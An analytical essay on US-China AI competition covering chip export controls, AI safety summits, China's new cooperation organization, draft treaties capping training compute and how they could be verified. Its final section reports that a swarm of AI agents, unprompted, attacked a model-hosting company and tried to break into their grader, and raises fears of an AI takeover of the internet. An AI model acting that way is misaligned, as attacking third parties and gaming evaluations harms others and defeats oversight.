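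Opponents say that the controls destroy the trust that any safety agreement would need. Lizzi Lee's question about cooperating on frontier safety while withholding frontier compute is the mildest version of this argument. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS's new controls took effect, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which industry needs for chips and weapons. The questions about back doors in the H20 may do more lasting harm. Members of Congress had proposed that exported chips should report their location, to prevent smuggling. A similar system would be one of the more practical ways to verify a limit on AI training, because each side could see where the other's chips were. Chinese officials first encountered the idea as a tool for enforcing an American embargo, and they will probably remember that if it is ever proposed as part of a treaty.

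However, the controls did not stop the United States and China from talking about AI in 2024, when the strictest rules were in force. Sullivan, judging his own work, later told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the Biden administration's approach had been to "compete like hell" while managing the rivalry through intensive diplomacy, and that this could survive even very powerful AI. China did break off talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024, but it blamed American arms sales to Taiwan, a dispute that removing every chip control would not have settled.

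Both arguments also depend on the controls slowing Chinese AI developers. If developers can get around them, the controls provide little extra time and hold China back less than Beijing claims. If the controls slow developers a great deal, easing them is a valuable concession for the United States to trade. It has already eased them in exchange for a share of Nvidia's revenue and a truce over rare earths, and neither deal required China to do anything about the dangers of AI.

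## AI summits and China's own governance proposals, 2023–2026

While the United States was tightening its chip controls, both it and China attended a series of AI summits and signed some of the same declarations. Almost none of these declarations obliged anyone to change their plans, which a declaration must do to hold a rival back.

### Bletchley and Seoul

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. His predecessor, Liz Truss, objected to his inviting China, but he argued that no serious strategy for AI could leave out a leading AI power. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, and joined the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories agreed that the most capable models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately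 or by accident, and promised to study the risks together. The declaration left each government free to regulate as it liked and did not require anyone to delay a model or share one for inspection.

On the second day Sunak met a smaller group of governments without China. Ten countries and the EU agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before and after release. This came closer to a real limit, since an alarming test result might delay a launch. But the arrangement was voluntary, and most of the companies that accepted it were American, so any burden fell mainly on China's rivals. Excluding China from the meeting also left Chinese developers out of the testing.

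Sixteen companies went further at the second summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each promised to publish thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below them. However, the companies set their own thresholds, judged for themselves whether a model had crossed one, and faced no penalty for changing their minds.

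Nine of the sixteen companies were American and only one, Zhipu AI, was Chinese. Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. By the end of 2025, twelve signers, none of them Chinese, had published the promised safety policies. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a separate set of commitments through a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, and tell the public more about the results, but did not say at what point they would stop.

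Governments promised less than companies did. In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would work towards shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model that could help terrorists make a biological weapon. China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign the statement. The leaders' session the day before included ten countries and the EU, but not China.

### Paris and New Delhi

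France and India co-chaired the third summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. The British government said the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

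Vance's objection to regulation is odd, because the statement contained none. But his refusal to sign is evidence against the theory that Washington was using the summits to restrain China. China had just signed, so an American government with that plan would have had good reason to keep it in the talks and ask for further commitments. Safety had also fallen so far down the agenda that Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity.

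More than 80 countries, this time including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed the declaration from the fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. The declaration relied on voluntary initiatives. Companies promised to share statistics on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. These commitments are useful, but they don't slow anyone's AI development.

| Text | United States | China | Could it slow a developer? |
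|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signed | Signed | No |
| Bletchley agreement on testing, 2023 | Signed | Not in the meeting | Slightly, if a company heeded a bad result |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | Nine companies at first | One company at first | Yes, by the company's own thresholds |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | Signed | Attended, did not sign | No |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Refused | Signed | No |
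| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Signed | Signed | No |

The summits were poorly suited to containing China, because the few provisions with any force applied mostly to American companies. American hawks could more plausibly complain that their own side had volunteered for restraint while Chinese developers stayed out, but even that complaint is weak because a company could easily loosen its own thresholds.

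### The institutes that met without China

China's complaint about being excluded is better founded. At the Seoul summit, leaders agreed to connect the government institutes that test frontier models for dangerous abilities. The resulting International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. China was not among its founding members, which were the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the EU.

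There was a reasonable security argument for leaving China out. The institutes study how well models can help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and some of them have access to American models before release. Chinese researchers working with them might learn something useful about both the weapons and the models. But that argument applies much more to sensitive test results than to methods, such as how to compare scores across languages or report a dangerous result. The organisers could have shared methods with a wider group and kept the rest among allies.

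China had not set up a national institute by November 2024, but neither had Australia or Kenya, which were both members. The choice of members is easier to explain by trust, or by alignment with Washington, than by who had an institute.

Exclusion from the network did not slow any Chinese developer, but it denied China a say in how the members measure danger. That could matter if governments made the network's tests a condition of selling AI in their markets, because companies that had helped shape the tests would find them easier to pass. The tests would then work like Salop and Scheffman's compulsory product standard. So far the members have not made the tests compulsory, and some have moved the other way. In 2025 the American government dropped the word "safety" from its institute's name and told it to concentrate on standards and innovation.

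*China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, published in India's World, says that advanced economies drove the four summits and that Beijing criticised the meetings for sidelining developing countries. This account fits Bletchley and Seoul better than the later two, one of which India hosted. But the more inclusive summits also required even less of participants.

### Beijing's initiative and action plan

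Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, a day after the United States tightened its chip controls and two weeks before the Bletchley summit. Much of the initiative could have appeared in any summit declaration, such as its calls for governments to keep AI under human control and assess systems by level of risk. But it also opposed forming "exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI, and using technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt supply chains.

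These last clauses are not binding, but to honour them the United States would have to drop its chip controls, while China could carry on as before. Judged by who would have to change their plans, the Chinese initiative was more obviously aimed at a rival than the Bletchley Declaration was. China has not kept to these clauses either. In December 2024 it banned gallium and germanium exports to the United States, a unilateral measure that disrupted a supply chain. Beijing would answer, correctly, that it was retaliating, but the initiative makes no exception for retaliation.

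The Chinese government followed this in 2024 with a plan to train people and build infrastructure in developing countries, and on 26 July 2025 with a broader programme. The *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (full text published by the state news agency Xinhua, 2025) calls AI a potential "international public good" that brings unprecedented opportunities and risks. The plan covers safety testing and shared standards, but also data centres, energy, open-source software and the use of AI in industry. None of it would cap what a country may build, and a developing country that followed all of it would end up with more AI than it has now.

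### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Fudan University reports that Premier Li Qiang also proposed a permanent international body, probably based in Shanghai, at the conference that issued the Action Plan. Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese diplomat, said the body would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would admit any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

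Representatives of 29 countries, including Foreign Minister Wang Yi for China, signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial*, 2026). Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed at the end of the month (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By early November, 38 countries had signed and China had become the first to ratify, according to Cao and Sun's report for the state news agency (*外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). The agreement takes effect on 26 November, at least for Russia, and China's government is its depositary (Klerk.ru, *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*).

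Waico's members include Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan and South Africa. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* points out that no G7 or EU country was among the first 29 signatories. A Chinese estimate says the first 37 members have nearly half of the world's population, but that looks high, because national figures add up to about 40%. More than two-fifths of the people in those 37 countries live in China.

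*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, summarises the WAICO agreement. A Council of members makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. Members are to share training and technology, match countries that need AI with those that supply it, build open-source software together, and support the UN's work on AI. They also undertake to reduce risks and promote safe and trustworthy AI, while respecting one another's sovereignty. SESEC lists no inspections, penalties or limits on development, so a member could apparently build a highly dangerous model without breaking any rule.

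So the organization cannot slow anyone, and its founders mainly want to speed up the countries that are behind. This aim is legitimate, and most members care more about it than about catastrophic risk. Xi presented the organization as China's answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the same audience that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. His attendance gave the organization some standing, although China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes the organization as an attempt to shape the rules outside the UN system.

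China's offers so far have been modest. Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. If all of them were split evenly among the other 37 members, each would get about 27 a year. He also promised cooperation centres with regional groups and an AI system for weather warnings.

China gains more because it hosts the headquarters, holds the treaty papers, and is by far the most capable developer among the members. The organization's main functions include harmonising technical standards and making systems work together, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from the RCC, an association of post-Soviet communications authorities. If members adopt standards that suit Chinese models, American companies could have to pay to adapt. The institute network might one day give its own members the same advantage.

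### A bid for influence?

Most Western commentators read the organization as a bid for influence. *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments published by the Slovak think tank CEIAS, gives three versions of this reading. Michael Caster, of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19, thinks China is building parallel institutions to make state control of information look normal. He argues that training officials and convening governments gradually determine what counts as good practice, even if the organization never replaces an existing institution. His view gets a little support from Lingua Sinica, which follows Chinese media and traces the agreement's "people-centered approach" to Xi's 2023 initiative.

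Veronika Blablová of CEIAS doubts that the agreement's main purpose is to set norms. On the evidence so far, she thinks it brings together work China was already doing with individual countries. It could also give Beijing a loyal group to support its positions at the UN and a channel for selling Chinese AI, in which case norms would spread through the software rather than through documents. Her reading fits the known facts best, since the agreement is vague on rules but fairly specific about training, technology and matching buyers with suppliers.

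Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Beijing wants open-weight models to become the global default so that American companies can no longer charge a premium for closed ones. India's World reports that Chinese models were used 78% more than American ones on the marketplace OpenRouter in the last week of June 2026, though that count excludes the many customers who buy directly from American companies. But anyone can run an open-weight model, so Chinese companies can't charge much for theirs either. Like the price-cutting firm in Salop and Scheffman, China would lose money too, and it would have to value influence highly to carry on.

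The members' own motives get less attention. A commentary in Ludovika, a Hungarian university publication, says that indebted countries such as Ethiopia and Kenya had little choice but to repay China's favours. This goes too far for Kenya, which also helped to found the institute network that left China out. Its government seems willing to join any group that offers something useful. Iran's aims are clearer. At the members' first meeting, in Beijing in November, an Iranian diplomat demanded affordable access to chips and models and attacked "unilateral coercive measures", while a colleague proposed a department for AI ethics (Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*).

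Washington gives such countries reasons to seek other partners. Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil had all joined before the American chip rule of November 2026 singled them out for extra licence requirements. India stayed out, apparently because it worries about depending on China for critical technology, though Indian companies use Chinese models to save money.

### American refusal and American clubs

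The Trump administration rejects international control of AI in principle. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States opposed all attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", and he repeated the point in New Delhi. Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said there that he wanted the whole world to use the "American AI stack", from the chips upwards. India's World, which quotes him, concludes that the United States and China both want to spread their technology and protect their advantages, the Americans through trusted partners and the Chinese through broad membership.

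On 15 November 2026, the day it restricted the renting of American chips, the US government announced a declaration with nine partners on protecting AI supply chains. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) lists Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They belong to Pax Silica, an initiative the State Department has said is not meant to isolate any one country. The partners will cooperate against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded that China opposes closed, exclusive groupings. Her description is fair, since the declaration was an agreement among a select group of suppliers. It had little to do with making AI safer.

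On paper, China's organization is open to any country. That same month Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, invited the United States to join (UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*). The invitation proves little about Chinese intentions, because Xie must have known that an administration opposed to global governance would refuse. Even if the United States had accepted, China would have given up only some control of the agenda. An offer to let foreign institutes test Chinese models before release would have been harder to make insincerely.

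### How worried is Beijing?

A government can use safety talk to win influence and still worry about safety. Most of the evidence for real concern in China comes from outside its major initiatives.

In February 2025, around the Paris summit, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association to represent the country in dealings with foreign safety institutes. Its backers included Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs. The association brings together existing universities and laboratories, but it has no large testing staff of its own and no power to stop a release. Its purpose was partly diplomatic, since foreign institutes had lacked an obvious Chinese partner. But its backers volunteered to discuss catastrophic risk with foreigners, which strongly suggests they did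 not think the risk was an American invention.

Several of the same scientists had already gone further than their government. In March 2024 Yao and other senior Chinese researchers met Western colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, in Beijing, and together they called for red lines for AI. Two of these were that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and that none should substantially help people build weapons of mass destruction. Such limits would bind Chinese laboratories as well as American ones. The signers spoke for themselves, but Xi wrote Yao an admiring letter three months later, so Yao had evidently not lost official favour by signing.

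Senior officials have also spoken about the danger. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that a driver who is not sure of the brakes cannot press the accelerator with confidence. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety, in a passage that dealt with public security and disasters. Neither statement by itself required China to give anything up, but the committee's is somewhat better evidence than Ding's speech because it was addressed to the party's own officials, who have to act on the committee's decisions.

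China's domestic rules did restrain its own developers at a time when the United States had no comparable licensing system. Since August 2023 a company has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Baidu, the search company, showed its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until 31 August, a delay of more than five months, which is longer than any summit declaration has held up a product.

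But the officials were mainly guarding against forbidden speech. Their technical standard for these assessments puts the most weight on political content, followed by discrimination, commercial violations and privacy. The rules also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China, so a laboratory could train a system with dangerous abilities without the rules ever applying. The assessments strongly suggest that Beijing can slow its companies, but they are only weak evidence that it would do so to prevent a catastrophe.

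Chinese regulators have since paid more attention to the dangers that worried the governments at Bletchley. In September 2024 a standards committee under the internet regulator published a governance framework that mentions the risk of AI escaping human control. A second edition a year later covered that risk and the misuse of open-weight models more fully, and a further framework came out on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay. The first two are guidance, not law. Testing does not seem to have kept up with the frameworks, since Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones. She adds that the new organization could do real good if it made its members test more rigorously.

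Open-weight models will be the hardest test of China's sincerity about AI safety, because safety concerns conflict with its pursuit of influence. The models win China users and goodwill in the countries that have joined its organization. But nobody can recall a model after release, and users can remove its safeguards. If Chinese evaluators find that a popular laboratory's next model could help someone make a pathogen, officials will have to decide whether to let the laboratory release it. Beijing has not yet had to make that decision in public.

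## Draft treaties to limit frontier AI

None of the summit declarations would have stopped a training run. Researchers outside government have designed agreements that could, and the numbers, membership rules and exit terms show who would lose by them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China halt frontier AI development together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies continue it jointly and deny the best chips to countries outside their scheme. These designs are not evidence of what Washington or Beijing intends, but any official proposal would have to settle the same questions.

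### A halt for both countries

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. They fear that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, could wipe out humanity if companies build it before anyone knows how to control it. Their draft treaty would therefore limit how many operations go into training a model and where anyone may keep AI chips.

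| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, with exceptions for uses such as medical technology |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Free |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned above 10²³ operations |
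| Keeping together chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the last rule would exempt hobbyists but cover any serious AI company. That many chips would need about a week to reach the lower training threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Governments would have 120 days to find all larger groups of chips and bring them into declared facilities. Big data centres could stay where they are, in private hands, with inspectors on site.

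The ban would start well below the amount of computation companies have already used to train models. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train V3, three times the limit. OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, twenty times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

The treaty would require American companies, as well as DeepSeek and Alibaba, to stop training frontier models. The proposal concedes that this "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", but that is only partly true, because companies could keep running and selling their existing models. American companies have the better existing models and most of the computing power to run them, and no Chinese company could lawfully train a new model to match. The United States would lose the chance to extend its lead,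 but China would also lose its best chance to catch up.

China would also lose ground in chips. The treaty would restrict research on more efficient AI chips and better ways to make them, while Huawei and its suppliers are still trying to catch up with Nvidia and TSMC. Chinese negotiators would surely ask whether rediscovering a method that TSMC already uses counts as restricted research. Washington and Beijing would both have to approve sales of chip-making machines between members, so the United States could keep its current restrictions.

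Finished chips, by contrast, would get a presumption of approval. China could again buy Nvidia's best chips if it installed them in monitored facilities. This is closer to Lutnick's idea of keeping Chinese developers dependent on American chips than to Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead. Treating chips differently from chipmaking machines suits the United States, but it also has a safety reason, because chips are useful for only a few years, whereas a factory would keep making them long after its owner had left the treaty.

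The research limits would cover work that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would not be restricted. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. By the proposal's estimate, the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of. The Chinese government could probably impose such limits by decree. In the United States, the courts have never settled whether the government may restrict dangerous ideas that private researchers develop independently, so the Chinese government might doubt that the US government could impose the same limits.

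### A council of two

The United States and China would be the only initial members of the council that runs the treaty, and the council would decide by consensus. It could amend the treaty for every member country, while the other members could only make recommendations. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also created two classes of member, but under this treaty the United States and China would have to give up the dangerous activity too. Members could not sell AI chips to countries that stayed out. If any country tried to build superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions, then sabotage, and as a last resort military strikes on its hardware. An Indian official would recognise this as what Coe and Vaynman called collusion, but might still prefer it to a race that India is unlikely to win.

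The consensus rule also lets each of the two countries veto short-notice inspections of suspected sites on its own territory, the kind of veto that Baruch had rejected. Inspectors at declared facilities would not need new permission, and both countries' intelligence services would keep watching. But if one country blocked an inspection of a suspected site, the other's main remedy would be to threaten sanctions or force, which it could do without a treaty.

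### An alliance without China

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, would start with domestic rules under which governments assess the largest training runs, currently those above about 10²⁶ operations. An international agency like the IAEA would set common standards and check that countries applied them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to countries the agency had found compliant. Finally, the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies would pool their money in one project to build frontier AI. His closest model for this is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and the United States gets first access. He expects Washington to make the final decisions and consult the others.

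This design would set no fixed limit on its members' computing. Belfield thought a single training run could reach 10²⁹ operations by 2030, using tens of millions of H100s or equivalent chips and as much electricity as a city of a million people. That is 100,000 times the limit in the other draft. He wants the allies to share the cost of runs this large.

He expects the agency to consist of American allies, and he lists a clear lead over any Chinese project among the alliance's advantages. He gives three reasons for leaving China out: the general hostility between China and the United States, China's objections to the chip controls, and the danger of Chinese espionage. He calls a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable, because frontier AI has too many military uses.

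Belfield also argues for the alliance on safety grounds, since a project far ahead of its rivals could take its time over security and testing. This argument is stronger than the similar one for chip controls because combining the American companies into one project would also end the race among them, though they would still have to choose to use their lead for safety. He compares the alliance with a purely private project and a purely national one on seven measures, ranking it first on five, including safety and peacefulness, and last on feasibility. He does not rank an agreement with China to go more slowly, which might have beaten all three on peacefulness.

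His plan includes ways to reassure the excluded states. He argues that a government that fears a surprise attack with advanced AI should fear it less from an alliance, because the United States could hardly persuade its allies and companies to join such a plan in secret. The project could tell adversaries when a training run would happen and how large it would be, and show them edited versions of its risk assessments and test results. In the last phase, it could become the main site for monitoring like that used in arms control. Countries that brought their rules up to standard could also start buying chips.

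Sharing test results would be useful, and the project could do it without giving up anything important. The argument about surprise attack is weaker. Belfield's list of allies includes Japan and Taiwan, and Beijing, which claims Taiwan as its own territory, is unlikely to be reassured by their presence. The offer of chips looks fair because it is conditional, like the Montreal Protocol's exception for outsiders that obeyed its limits. But Belfield expects China not to join the agency that would judge compliance. The scheme would be much easier to defend if the agency agreed to inspect and certify non-members on equal terms.

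Belfield responds to the charge of antagonism by arguing that the 2024 export controls already cut China off completely, so a conditional ban would be milder. That was reasonable when he wrote it, but the United States relaxed its controls in January 2026, so a ban that China had no practical way to lift would now leave Beijing worse off.

### Start dates and exits

A treaty with equal limits can still favour one side, depending on when it is signed. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines a cap on training compute that China and the NATO countries sign while American models are about seven months ahead. The size of that lead would affect what each government wanted from the rest of the treaty.

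A simplified example shows how much a freeze's start date matters. Suppose American companies release a new generation of models every 14 months and Chinese companies match each one seven months later. If a freeze begins six months after an American release, the United States stays a generation ahead for as long as the treaty lasts. If it begins eight months after the release, the two countries are level. Smaller upgrades between generations would reduce the effect, but negotiators would still fight over the date, much as Katō fought in 1921 to keep a battleship that had just joined his fleet.

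A long interval between signing and the start of the limits would favour the United States. Scher and colleagues would let companies keep using any model they had trained before the treaty took effect, so everyone would have a reason to hurry, and the United States could finish more models in that time because it has more chips.

The terms for ending a treaty could undo whatever its start date had settled. Finke looked at earlier agreements, including the Washington naval treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and found none that defined the conditions under which it had achieved its purpose and could end. The table gives Finke's grades for how accurately several possible conditions would track the real danger. The last column is an inference from Finke's discussion and from the American advantage in chips.

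| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Who would gain influence or advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | The country with the most chips ready on the day |
| Withdrawal after "extraordinary events" | Low | The country that can restart fastest |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Whoever decides what counts as an incident |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | Any country whose membership the treaty requires |
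| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Countries content with the limits, since they can dispute the progress |

Finke recommends a compromise in which the limits would run for five years while a new organisation worked out conditions for relaxing them. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could leave on four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest builders have taken to complete a frontier data centre. That would let members respond if a country outside the treaty suddenly began to catch up.

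The draft by Scher and colleagues has no end date, and a country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making machines under supervision, so it would gain almost nothing by leaving.

These two sets of terms give power to different countries. If the limits lapse unless everyone agrees to renew them, the country that expects to win a renewed race can end them by refusing. That would probably be the United States, which has more chips. If the limits continue until both agree to lift them, the country that prefers the freeze can keep it in place by refusing. A gradual exit would reduce the danger in both cases. Finke envisages the cap rising in steps, and if each step were small enough for both countries to reach it before the next, having more chips would be less of an advantage.

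### A pause that leaves research free

A cap on compute does not by itself stop progress, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. On past trends, the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued under a cap of 10²⁴ operations, then after *n* years a training run at the limit would produce a model as capable as one that needed 3ⁿ times as many operations when the cap began. The table compares such a cap with a pause that also stops research on efficiency.

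| Years after the pause begins | Value of a run at the cap if research continues (operations at the starting efficiency) | Value if research stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁴ |
| 7 | 2.2 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁴ |

If research were unrestricted, a training run at the cap would be as effective after a little over four years as a run of 10²⁶ operations was at the start. This would happen before the end of Finke's first five-year term. Monitoring would also get harder. The smallest group of chips worth monitoring would fall by two-thirds each year, from 16 H100s to fewer than two after two years. Progress might be slower in practice, because the trend comes from years when companies were also running ever larger experiments.

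The same choice affects who leads. Suppose the seven-month American lead comes entirely from better methods. If methods improve threefold a year, American methods are 3^(7/12), or about 1.9, times as efficient as Chinese ones. Under the cap, both countries use the same number of operations, so only their methods matter. If both keep improving threefold a year, the United States stays seven months ahead. If Chinese methods instead improve by a factor of 3.5 a year, China catches up in just over four years. If they improve by a factor of only 2.5, the American advantage grows to a factor of about 4.7 after five years.

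Some of the American lead comes from having more chips, and a cap would remove that part immediately. China might therefore prefer a pause that allows research to continue, since the countries would then compete more on ideas than on chips. But testing ideas also takes chips, and American laboratories could still run many more small experiments. A pause that also stopped research would keep the countries closer to where they started, which would suit whichever country expected to fall behind.

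A government that offered to cap compute but not research could be acting in good faith. Research bans are intrusive and hard to check, and even Scher and colleagues say they are normally a bad idea. But the government would be offering a delay of a few years, and it should say so.

### What each kind of check reveals

Neither government would rely on the other's word for any of this. There are four broad kinds of checks, and they differ in what a rival would learn from them.

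| Kind of check | What a rival learns | Is it ready? |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Where the chips are, how many there are and of what type | Yes, but other evidence has to confirm them |
| Inspections | The layout of data centres, and the code and data behind some training runs | Yes for counting chips, only partly for telling what they are doing |
| Chip tracking | Who buys chips, and how many | Soon for new chips, more slowly for those already sold |
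| Hardware guarantees | In principle, little beyond whether a chip is obeying the rules | Probably two to five years away in a form secure against a state |

Declarations are the least demanding of these measures, and the naval powers exchanged similar lists of battleships in 1922. Satellites can help check them, because a data centre with 10,000 H100s is large and hot and uses a lot of power. An honest Chinese declaration could be embarrassing, because Beijing would have to tell Washington where its smuggled chips were. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

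Inspectors could start counting chips as soon as the governments let them in, but finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could rule out large training runs by limiting those connections, without reading anyone's data. They would have more trouble telling whether a finished model was doing forbidden research. Belfield would start with remote monitoring that shows whether chips are busy without revealing the content of their work, and would add inspections later. The IAEA took more than a decade to agree on its own standard model for inspections.

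Belfield thinks a basic chip registry could begin with reports from only five American companies and TSMC. That would cover the Western supply chain but not Huawei's, so a treaty with China would need a Chinese registry too. Scher and colleagues would also post monitors at the chip factories. They expect governments to register the largest existing clusters on the first day and those of about 100 chips by day 100, while the smallest could take two years.

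Hardware guarantees are features built into a chip that could confirm its location, limit its connections or stop it working without approval. They might make many inspections unnecessary. A 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers estimated that secure versions would take two to five years to develop. Scher and colleagues still used that estimate late in 2025 because they knew of no significant progress since. Less secure versions could be ready within months. But a government that can switch off another country's chips could use that power against it, and most of these chips would be American designs. Chinese officials were already suspicious of the H20 chip, so they would probably insist on examining the designs or building the features themselves.

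Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that problems like these have caused most attempts at arms control to fail. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a country is complying without endangering its security, and sometimes no level of monitoring does both. Suppose, hypothetically, that China will sign only if inspectors have a 60% chance of catching American cheating, and that the United States will accept at most a 20% chance of losing an important secret. If inspections that meet China's requirement carry a 35% risk of a leak, the two governments cannot agree, even if both intend to comply. A hardware guarantee that lowered the risk to 15% would make a deal possible.

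The difficulty is unusually severe for AI because the secrets are easy to copy. An inspector who reads training code may leave with much of what makes a model good, whereas counting battleships doesn't give a rival the ships. The leading country has the most to lose. The draft by Scher and colleagues offers some protection. Inspectors could not carry away data, and neither government would get the other's models without the owner's consent. However, the treaty's technical staff would have to give both governments everything else relevant to compliance, unfiltered.

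The weaker country has more reason to fear for its data centres. The draft would gather chips in known places partly so that other countries could disable them if necessary, and it authorises military strikes on hardware as a last resort. A Chinese general would see a complete register of Chinese clusters as a list of targets. The Soviet Union had similar reasons to worry about surveyors in its uranium mines in 1946.

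Scher and colleagues would allow lighter inspection at military and intelligence sites, though they admit that different rules for different sites might seem unfair. These are also the sites a rival would most want to see. Better monitoring technology would ease this conflict more than cleverer treaty language, and research on it would expose very little. The draft's suggested first stage includes such research, which either government could start funding before signing anything.

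## The September 2026 call to slow frontier AI

Unlike the researchers who drafted those treaties, Dario Amodei runs a company that sells AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) asked the whole industry, including his own company, Anthropic, to improve its models more slowly. He gave two reasons. First, he wrote, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that summer. Nobody had asked the agents to attack it, and they tried to break into the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

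Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would check that they had. When an open letter called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

### What he asked for

The plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the same continuing access as its employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately, without waiting for its competitors. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. They would need the government's help, because competitors who agree to hold back may be breaking antitrust law. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all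 China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of possible agreement with Beijing, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

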